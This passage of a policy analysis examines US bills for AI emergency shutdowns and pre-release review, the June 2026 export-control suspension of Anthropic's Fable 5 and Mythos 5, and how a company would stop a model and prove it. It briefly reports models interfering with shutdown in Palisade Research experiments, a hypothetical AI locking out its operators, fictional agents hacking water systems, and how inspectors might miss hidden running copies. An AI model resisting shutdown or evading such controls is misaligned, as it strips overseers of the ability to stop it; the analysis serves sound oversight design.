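Requiring a judge's approval gives better protection against a false pretext, because officials have to present evidence before they can shut a system down. The protection is incomplete because judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and in an urgent case they may hear only the government's side.

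Officials could also misuse the power by failing to use it. Suppose a commerce secretary ignored clear warnings about a company run by a political ally. An evaluator could report the danger, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would let the evaluator ask a court for a suspension. Both would also prevent other agencies from intervening. A useful addition would require the Secretary to explain to Congress in writing, within a few days, any decision not to act on an evaluator's warning.

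Foreign governments also worry about misuse, because many of their businesses depend on American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. That report came out the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. A law that required shutdown orders to be published and let courts review them could reassure foreign customers somewhat, but it would also confirm that the US government can cut off their service.

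### Powers the government already has

President Trump argued in September that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, Business Standard reports. Several existing laws could apply to an AI model, but Congress did not write any of them to stop one that is out of control.

| Existing power | What it could do to a model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
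| Export controls | Require a licence before foreign nationals can use it, even inside the US | Doesn't directly cover American users |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreign countries or nationals have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | Needs a foreign threat and exempts many informational materials |
| Supply-chain rules | Keep a company's products out of defence contracts | Doesn't stop sales to private customers |
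| Communications Act, section 706 | Let the president close wire-communication facilities during war or a threat of war | No court has settled whether it reaches a data centre running AI |

Export controls are the most practical of these, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed. But that order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. So the government's power to stop a model would depend on how well a company checks its users' identities, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

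Companies also have few procedural protections under export controls. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. A company can still argue that an exempted decision violates the Constitution or exceeds the agency's powers, but it can't ask a judge to review whether the evidence supported it.

A commentary on the June order, published on LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI's site, took no position on whether the order was wise. It argued that the government had been caught by surprise, had relied on powers of doubtful legality and had given the company no due process, and that Congress should fix this quickly. This gives even people who distrust the government a reason to support a new law, because a law can limit an emergency power as well as create one.

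The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an order that bypassed the procedure. Anthropic's draft would bar other departments and officers from suspending a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause. Homeland Security would gain a new power and Commerce would keep its export controls, so a company could face separate orders from both.

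The FRONTIER Act's clause has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials could claim that they were restricting a model to keep it from foreign spies, and not mention a catastrophe. The clause would still apply if imminent catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the reason, so a court could investigate their actual reasons, but that can take months.

### Constitutional objections

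A president can't shut down a private company's model merely because the danger is serious. According to the legal analysis *Governing AI R&D* (2025), "authority must flow from Congress". In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, largely because Congress had not given him that power. Either House bill would provide the authority to order a shutdown, but companies could still object on several other grounds.

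The Fifth Amendment's due process clause requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. This usually means a hearing, but courts make an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately. A mine's owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days and then go to court.

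Each House bill is weaker than the mining law in a different way. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day period, but a secretary who doesn't answer still complies with the Act. The FRONTIER Act gives the company a proper hearing, but the company may have to wait 40 days for the result and longer for review by a judge. Both bills probably satisfy the Constitution in an obvious emergency, but a court would be more troubled by a long suspension based on weak evidence.

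A separate doctrine, *substantive due process*, protects certain basic rights even when the government follows fair procedures. *Governing AI R&D* concludes that AI regulations won't raise problems under this doctrine.

**Free speech.** A *prior restraint* is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* argues that restricting a model's open release or access to it through an API would be a prior restraint. It treats the model as a tool, not as a speaker in its own right, and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the model's algorithms and the text it generates, but probably not its weights.

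The government's best reply is that it is stopping conduct rather than speech. An order that prevents agents from breaking into water systems restricts hacking, even though the agents work by producing text. That reply is much less convincing if the order shuts down a chatbot that millions of people use to write and find information, so a narrow order is easier to defend than a complete shutdown.

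In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft fits that rule best because the government would have to start the court case, whereas under both House bills the company has to sue. If judges treated a suspension as a restraint on speech, the FRONTIER Act's bar on reviewing provisional orders would be the part most likely to fail.

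**Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a severe enough regulation can count as a taking. Neither House bill offers compensation. A company would have difficulty winning compensation for a short suspension. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh the circumstances of each case.

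An AI company could argue that its property loses value much faster than land. A provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days. If competitors overtake a model within a year, the shutdown would take up more than a third of its time as a leading product. The argument would be stronger against the AI Kill Switch Act, because its orders have no end date.

A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. The House bills' triggers are imprecise, and neither bill explains how likely a future harm has to be. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post on risk management, similarly criticizes the California and federal proposals, arguing that companies need to know what evidence would lead to a shutdown.

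This is weaker as a constitutional argument than it looks, though, because the heaviest penalties apply to a company that disobeys an order, and by then the company has instructions to follow. The FRONTIER Act requires the order to describe the dangerous circumstances with "reasonable particularity" and to list the restrictions. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar requirement, so a badly written order to "reduce the risk" could leave a company unsure how to comply and give it a good defence.

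The officials' discretion makes the vague triggers matter more. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control so broadly that the Secretary of Homeland Security could nearly always find a covered incident at a large company. The proportionality rule would then be the only real limit on a shutdown order, and judges would have to interpret it after the company had already obeyed.

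## Blocking a model before release

Some members of Congress want the government to be able to block a model before anyone outside the company can use it. By the time the government issues an emergency order against a model in use, customers depend on it and it may have done harm. An order also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Withdrawing a model that people already use also causes trouble. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that after export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis and a legal technology firm sued. A company that learns of a problem before release loses sales but doesn't have to cut off existing customers.

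The idea of blocking a model before release predates the 2026 bills. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill dates from 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. Three bills in the present Congress take up the idea in very different ways.

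### Review by the National Security Agency

Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who also announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, access to a "covered foundation model" before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, developers would also supply information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

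The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with the option of "a single 30-day extension", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

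The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. MeriTalk gives no computing threshold for a covered model, so it is hard to estimate how many reviews the NSA would have to do each year.

The 30-day deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also gives a developer a reason to answer questions slowly. If the 30 days begin when the developer first grants access, every late document leaves the NSA less time. Starting the 30 days only when the developer has supplied everything on a fixed list would mostly solve this.

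The review as MeriTalk describes it is also narrow. A model that resists shutdown but is mediocre at hacking and chemistry might pass.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. By June 2026 it had two cosponsors and had not been debated on the floor, according to *S. 2938* on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would look for a wider range of dangers than the NSA would, including loss of control and attempts by a model to hide its abilities.

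Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) makes release depend on the developer's cooperation with the evaluation programme, but sets no pass mark. A developer could cooperate, receive a report that its model gives expert help with nerve agents, and still release the model the next day. FedScoop's report that systems would be "sidelined" until their developers had shown compliance therefore makes the programme sound more like a safety approval than it is. The evaluation results would feed into yearly recommendations to Congress on a permanent system, which could include licences.

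The bill sets no deadline for testing a model and doesn't define "participate", so it is unclear what would happen if the department did nothing. A developer that had enrolled and answered every request could argue that it had complied, even if the tests hadn't started. The department could argue that participation lasts until the tests are over, and that reading might delay a release for months.

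Read strictly, the bill would prohibit all covered releases between enactment and the programme's launch, because developers couldn't yet take part in the programme. The same problem could arise after seven years, when the programme would end unless Congress renewed it, because the bill doesn't expressly end the ban on deployment at the same time. A court would probably avoid such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

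Biometric Update says the fine is high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but that depends on how far it exceeds the minimum. Alder, the invented company that earns about $5.5 million a day from its model, could pay the minimum of $1 million a day and keep more than four-fifths of its revenue, though the bill sets no maximum.

S. 2938 counts an open-source release as deployment, so Birch, which gives away its weights, would have to take part in its evaluation program before publishing them. Once the weights are public, a government can no longer stop the model from spreading. The bill would let officials study the model before release, but wouldn't let them block it if Birch had cooperated.

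### A pause until a regulator exists

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Landes lists the companion bills as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bills would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. At $2.50 per chip-hour and under the earlier assumptions, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million, a tenth of the cost of reaching the threshold in S. 2938.

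Companies would still need the department's permission after the pause. They would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. They would also have to submit plans before developing it and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level of cognitive performance.

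Roll Call reports a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is the hardest to apply because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. The department would have to decide how much ability to deceive is too much.

An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. With penalties that severe, developers would need to know in advance which abilities the law prohibits.

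If the department never started work, the pause would continue. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

| Bill | What triggers the bar | Who lifts it | If the agency does nothing |
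|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Plans to release a covered model or a substantially modified version | The NSA, by completing its review; the developer must generally follow its recommendations | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
| S. 2938 | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations | The developer, by taking part and supplying what the Energy Department requests | Unclear, because testing has no deadline |
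| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development of a system at or above 10²⁵ operations | The new department, by hiring staff and setting rules; it then approves each deployment | The pause continues |

The sponsors of the pause rely heavily on the Hugging Face incident. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, emphasises that OpenAI took "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach, though by OpenAI's own dates, it took ten days.

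The incident is a much stronger argument for limiting development than for checking models before release. The NSA review and the deployment ban in S. 2938 apply when a model leaves the company, so OpenAI could have run the same internal test under either. A pause on development might have prevented OpenAI from building the unreleased model.

### Delaying a safe model or releasing a dangerous one

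A review can hold back a safe model or let a dangerous one through. With each day of delay, the developer loses more revenue and users go longer without the model's benefits. A dangerous model may do no harm for weeks after release and then cause a great deal at once.

A rough test is that a review is worth the wait when

*p × d × L > C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *d* is the chance that the review detects the danger and prevents the harm, *L* is the harm a dangerous release would cause, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $3 million a day and reviewers catch half of dangerous models. A 30-day review then costs $90 million and a 60-day review $180 million. The table shows how likely the danger has to be for the review to be worth its cost.

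| Harm from a dangerous release | 30-day review | 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 18% | 36% |
| $10 billion | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| $100 billion | 0.18% | 0.36% |

These figures support reviewing models that could cause a catastrophe and weigh against reviewing models that could cause only moderate damage. Lost revenue can overstate the cost of delay, because some customers will buy an older model instead, or understate it, because others may be waiting for a tool that finds security flaws or helps develop a drug. An open-weight release raises *L*, since nobody can undo it.

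*d* depends on what the reviewers are looking for. They can test fairly directly whether a model can explain how to make a weapon, but rare misbehaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 30,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. If the rate is one in 10 million, the chance falls to about 0.3%, yet a company's agents completing 3 million tasks a day would do it about once every three days.

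Incident reporting is worth keeping even if Congress requires testing before deployment. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, called such testing important but "not enough" and urged lawmakers to add reports of harmful events.

### Agency capacity

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that S. 2938 provides no new funding. The bill asks the Energy Secretary to recommend any extra resources, but that advice isn't due until 270 days after the programme has to start. The *Review* also objects that the duty to supply information, backed by fines, would in practice create a regulatory scheme, even though the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate developers. Hawley answers that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

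The department has relevant experience, since it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does national security research. But it may not have staff who can test frontier models, and the bill doesn't provide for hiring any.

Too few staff at the NSA would create a safety problem, because models could go on sale once the deadline passed even if their reviews were unfinished. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a shortage would instead prolong the pause. Suppose five companies each release a new or substantially modified model every two months, which makes 30 reviews a year. If each review takes the full 60 days, the NSA needs about five teams working at once. With only three teams, it could finish about 18 reviews, and the other 12 models could go on sale without a completed review.

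Gottheimer argues that private testers couldn't carry out the reviews because they lack the capacity and security clearances. His bill would make the reviews compulsory, while the June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary access. He has also pressed Congress to fund CISA properly, but CISA would not carry out these reviews.

### Delay and foreign competition

Gottheimer responds to the complaint about delay by saying his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The 60-day limit makes that believable for a model that takes a year to build. It is less convincing for frequent updates, particularly if the rules treat repairing a faulty safeguard as a substantial modification. An exception for urgent security fixes would help.

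The Sanders–Casar pause has no such limit, and critics fear that American companies would stop while foreign rivals continued. Landes writes that a pause without a parallel international agreement could weaken the country's competitive position without reducing the underlying risk. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. That is a fair argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the concern about foreign rivals. To address that concern, the bill would require the United States to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls to support it, though the domestic pause wouldn't wait for an agreement.

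Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, supported a ban on developing superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

An open-ended pause would also be harder to defend in court. In *Freedman*, the film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short, fixed period. If judges treated a model's release as speech, the NSA's deadline would come closer to meeting that requirement than a pause lasting until a department has enough staff.

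### Leaks of model weights

Testing can create a new risk if the government receives a copy of the model's weights, because that copy could be stolen. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief could run the model where no shutdown order could be enforced.

S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary request weights but sets no rules for storing or deleting them. The Energy Department's laboratories have long experience guarding nuclear weapon designs. Gottheimer's point about clearances is also partly reassuring, because NSA staff work with secrets every day. But in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the NSA, and criminals and foreign governments used them within weeks.

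Government testers could avoid holding a copy of the model by running their tests on the developer's machines. The developer might then see the questions, which is a problem when a test draws on classified knowledge of weapons. Government staff could instead run the tests on a sealed computer at the developer's premises that neither side can copy from. This would protect both the model and the questions, but someone would have to build and inspect a computer for each company before the reviews could begin.

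## Carrying out an order and proving it was done

A company that received an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to carry it out with its own staff and equipment, because the bill gives officials no way to shut systems down themselves. The bill requires the company to keep certain controls ready. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules for those controls.

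The House bill makes only the bluntest controls and account blocking compulsory. The Secretary must consider requiring the other controls but does not have to require them. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), says companies would have to be able to "throttle" their systems, but throttling (slowing a system down) is one of the controls left to the Secretary's discretion.

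| Measure, mildest first | Status in the bill | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Required | Other accounts; commands already under way |
| Restrict access to approved groups | Required only for risky users or patterns of use | The approved groups' agents |
| Disable a capability | To be considered | Every other use of the model |
| Cut computing power | To be considered | Everything, but more slowly |
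| Stop new requests | Required, as part of stopping inference | Answers in progress, unless the company cancels them |
| Move customers to an older version | To be considered | Customers' services, and perhaps the agent's plan |
| Shut down fully | Required | Programs an agent has started elsewhere; outside copies of the model |

### Inside a hosted service

A request to a hosted model first reaches a *gateway*, which checks the customer's account. Filters check the request for forbidden content, and a scheduler passes it to a server whose chips hold the weights. If the customer is running an agent, another program, often on the customer's own computer, carries out the model's tool calls and sends back the results for the model to choose the next step. An agent therefore makes many requests, and the company hosting the model can interrupt it at any of them.

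Alder, the fictional company whose agents broke into several water companies, could start by cancelling the access keys of the accounts involved. The agents' programs would then get an error message instead of their next instruction. But any command already running on a water company's computer would continue, and whoever controlled the agents could open a new account or use a stolen key.

If Alder didn't know which accounts were responsible, it could restrict the service to groups it trusts, such as customers whose identity it has checked. That only works if it has reliable information about its users.

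Disabling a capability is more selective. Alder could reject requests that let the model use outside tools, which would reduce its agents to chatbots. It could also add a *classifier*, a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers, to block certain kinds of hacking. Neither step changes the weights, so the model keeps the ability, and a user who gets around the classifier can still use it.

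Cutting computing power gives people more time to respond. If the agents make 6,000 requests an hour and Alder limits them to 600, an attack that would have taken two hours takes 20 hours. If Alder slows the whole service rather than just the suspect accounts, it also slows down honest customers.

Alder could close the gateway to all new requests within moments, but its servers might still be working on earlier ones. An answer that takes several minutes could contain another harmful tool call. To stop inference completely, Alder also has to cancel the answers already in progress.

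Moving customers to an older version keeps their services running, although software designed for the new model may work badly with the old one. An agent's requests usually include the history of its task, so the older model would also receive the plan to break into the next water company and might continue with it. Alder would have to end the agents' sessions before making the change.

For a full shutdown, Alder has to stop every server that has the weights in memory, including those its researchers use and those at partner cloud companies. It must also turn off the software that automatically replaces stopped servers, and lock the stored weights so that nobody can reload them. Even then, a program an agent had installed in a water company's network would keep running until somebody there removed it.

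The switch also has to work if the model tries to block it. In experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the shutdown controls on separate machines with separate passwords, and by making sure staff can cut the network connection or the power by hand.

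The bill doesn't require companies to practise using the switch. A ten-minute test of a full stop would cost Alder about $38,000 in revenue, a small loss compared with discovering during an attack that the switch doesn't work.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 is the best public evidence of how such a cut-off works. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "until further notice". The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

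Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, identifies the two powers the letter cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

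It is doubtful whether either power covers access to a hosted model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce took the position that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival might collect enough answers to train a similar model, a method called *distillation*. But the essay notes that under the department's own rules, theoretical access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

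Several first-hand records show how quickly the cut-off happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's public status notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces one from the cloud company AWS. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute until it stopped answering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers the models' return.

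| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, about 9:26 p.m. | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Willison's access to Fable 5 ends |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
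| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services; cloud platforms are to follow |

The times of the two status notices assume that the copies use Coordinated Universal Time, as they appear to.

Willison's access ended more than an hour after the status page announced the suspension, and four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. If Alder took that long to stop its agents while they were breaking into another water company every two hours, they would break into two more. Anthropic first had to work out how to comply with an unexpected legal order, so a company facing an active attack might move faster.

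The case also shows how a narrow order can lead to a complete shutdown. Commerce restricted access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no mechanism to separate them from other users, so everyone lost access. The same could happen under the AI Kill Switch Act if the Secretary's rules left out the milder measures, because an official could then order a proportionate restriction that the company could carry out only by shutting down the whole service.

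Restoring access took far longer than removing it. Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement, and says the classifier blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, an arrangement that combines two of the bill's milder measures. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

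The order may have slowed the repairs because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on staff access could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce exempted the foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. A shutdown order should let repair staff keep working on the model under supervision.

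In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, including Lieu, asked the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide. Lieu's own bill does not specify those criteria either.

Customers lost the two models but kept Anthropic's others. Willison's error message told him to use Opus 4.8, which was apparently a poor substitute for some businesses. Legion LegalTech, the legal technology firm that sued, said Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the firm claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, though a company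 asking a court for urgent help has an incentive to describe its losses that way. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

The two sides disagree about whether the cut-off made anyone safer. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method for bypassing the safeguards made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, an attacker could have used another model.

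The June events are much weaker evidence about stopping an out-of-control AI system. The concern was that people might misuse the models, not that the models were acting on their own, and Anthropic obeyed within hours despite disagreeing with the order. The order also did not require Anthropic to stop inference, and the company almost certainly kept running Fable 5 internally, because government researchers tested both the model's old and new safeguards. Cutting off customers would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI.

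### Preserving the evidence and checking compliance

A company that receives an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable".

Storing the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would cost only about $40 a month at the storage price used earlier. But investigators may need more than the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so an investigator couldn't tell from the weights alone how Fable 5 would have answered a customer. The company should also have to keep the classifiers, settings and hidden instructions in use at the time.

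The notice must go to each operator or user of the system "to the extent practicable" and explain how the order might affect them. Read literally, the requirement applies even if the order blocks only one account, so a company might have to notify millions of people about a restriction that doesn't affect them. The bill also has no exception for a notice that would prompt a suspect to move to another service.

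Once the company confirms that it has complied, the Secretary must check through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The bill sets no deadline for this check, and the duty to carry it out never begins if the company does not confirm. The Secretary could still investigate and fine the company for failing to confirm.

Anyone with an account can do the simplest check, which is to test whether the model still responds, as Willison did. His script established the minute at which one customer lost access, but it couldn't have detected a copy running for the company's own staff. Telemetry covers more because the company can report how heavily its chips are used. However, usage may not fall if the company has reassigned the chips to another model, and the figures come from the company itself.

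On-site inspections are likely to find a large violation but miss a small one. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a two-terabyte model, and four servers with eight chips each would have some memory left to run it. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers. If inspectors check 300 of them at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding the model if it is running on 1% of the servers, but only about a 9% chance if it is running on four.

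Inspectors could improve those odds by starting with the stored weights. A server has to load the weights from somewhere, so a reliable record of every copy would give inspectors a short list of servers to check. The record would have to start before the order, because a hidden copy might already exist by then.

A partial restriction is harder to verify than a shutdown. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to use a forbidden capability, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An order to disable a capability would therefore need a pass mark, such as the share of test attacks the filter must stop.

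### Limits of a company-run switch

No order can recall weights that someone has downloaded or stolen. A thief could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Renting the four servers would then cost about $80 an hour at $2.50 per chip.

The government could still limit the spread of a copy. It could ask download sites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run the model, which would stop some users and make the model more expensive for others. Those requests wouldn't affect someone who kept the files on private machines, or a company in a country that didn't cooperate. The bill lets the Secretary investigate abroad but gives no power to shut down a foreign operator's copy.

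A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity. The disruption would be worse for a hospital or an electricity company that had no manual alternative. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order. An order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so on a literal reading, the Secretary could ignore the harm the shutdown would cause. Congress could correct this by adding that harm to the proportionality test.

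Customers can prepare for a shutdown by keeping a second supplier or an older model ready and testing the process of switching to it. According to TechTarget, some companies already put terms similar to a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that the switch would be a security weakness. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in it. The article warns that attackers could likewise use a mandatory kill switch to disable AI systems that run banks, power grids and water supplies.

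The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Clipper Chip gave outsiders a way into other people's messages, while the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company. Anthropic could already turn off its models in June without any law requiring it to build a switch. But the danger would grow if companies responded to the law by connecting all their systems to one fast control. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would make it harder for a single thief or angry employee to misuse that control, though it would also cause a short delay.

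A company-run switch also depends on the company noticing the problem. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) argues for the bill by saying that OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days", but a switch would have made no difference during that time unless somebody had known to use it. The company must also be willing to stop a product that may provide much of its income.

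### Fines of $2 million and $20 million a day

The AI Kill Switch Act would set two levels of fines. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day if it had no working switch or failed to report an incident. It could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, or for failing to preserve evidence, notify users or confirm compliance afterwards.

These sums are very large for the smallest companies the bill covers but modest for the largest. The table compares a company that earns $500 million a year, the minimum for coverage, with Anthropic, which said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year.

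| | Company at the minimum | Anthropic at its May rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $1.37 million | $129 million |
| $2 million fine, as a share of daily revenue | 146% | 1.6% |
| $20 million fine, as a share of daily revenue | 1,460%, or about 15 times | 15.5% |

The lower fine is enough to make even a large company build a switch. If building one cost $50 million, the fines for not having it could exceed that within 26 days. The fine is a much weaker reason to report an incident, because a report could lead to a shutdown. A company that hid an incident for 60 days would owe at most $120 million, which is less than Anthropic earned in one day at its May rate.

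Whether the higher fine would deter a large company depends on how much of its revenue comes from the model. At Anthropic's May revenue rate, a model that brought in 10% of revenue would earn about $13 million a day, which is less than the fine, while one that brought in 40% would earn about $52 million. If the company defied an order for ten days, the second model would bring in $515 million, and the company would pay at most $200 million in fines. Even if running the model cost half of that revenue, the company would still profit.

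The Secretary can fine a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing, although the fine could cover the days before the hearing. It could also be well below the maximum, because the Secretary must consider the company's good faith, its record and whether it disclosed the violation itself.

A court order would probably deter a large company more. The Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge to order compliance. Managers who disobeyed the judge would risk punishment for contempt of court. The company would also lose customers if it kept running a system that the government had publicly called dangerous. The bill itself has no criminal penalties, whereas the export-control law behind the June letter allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals who deliberately break the rules.

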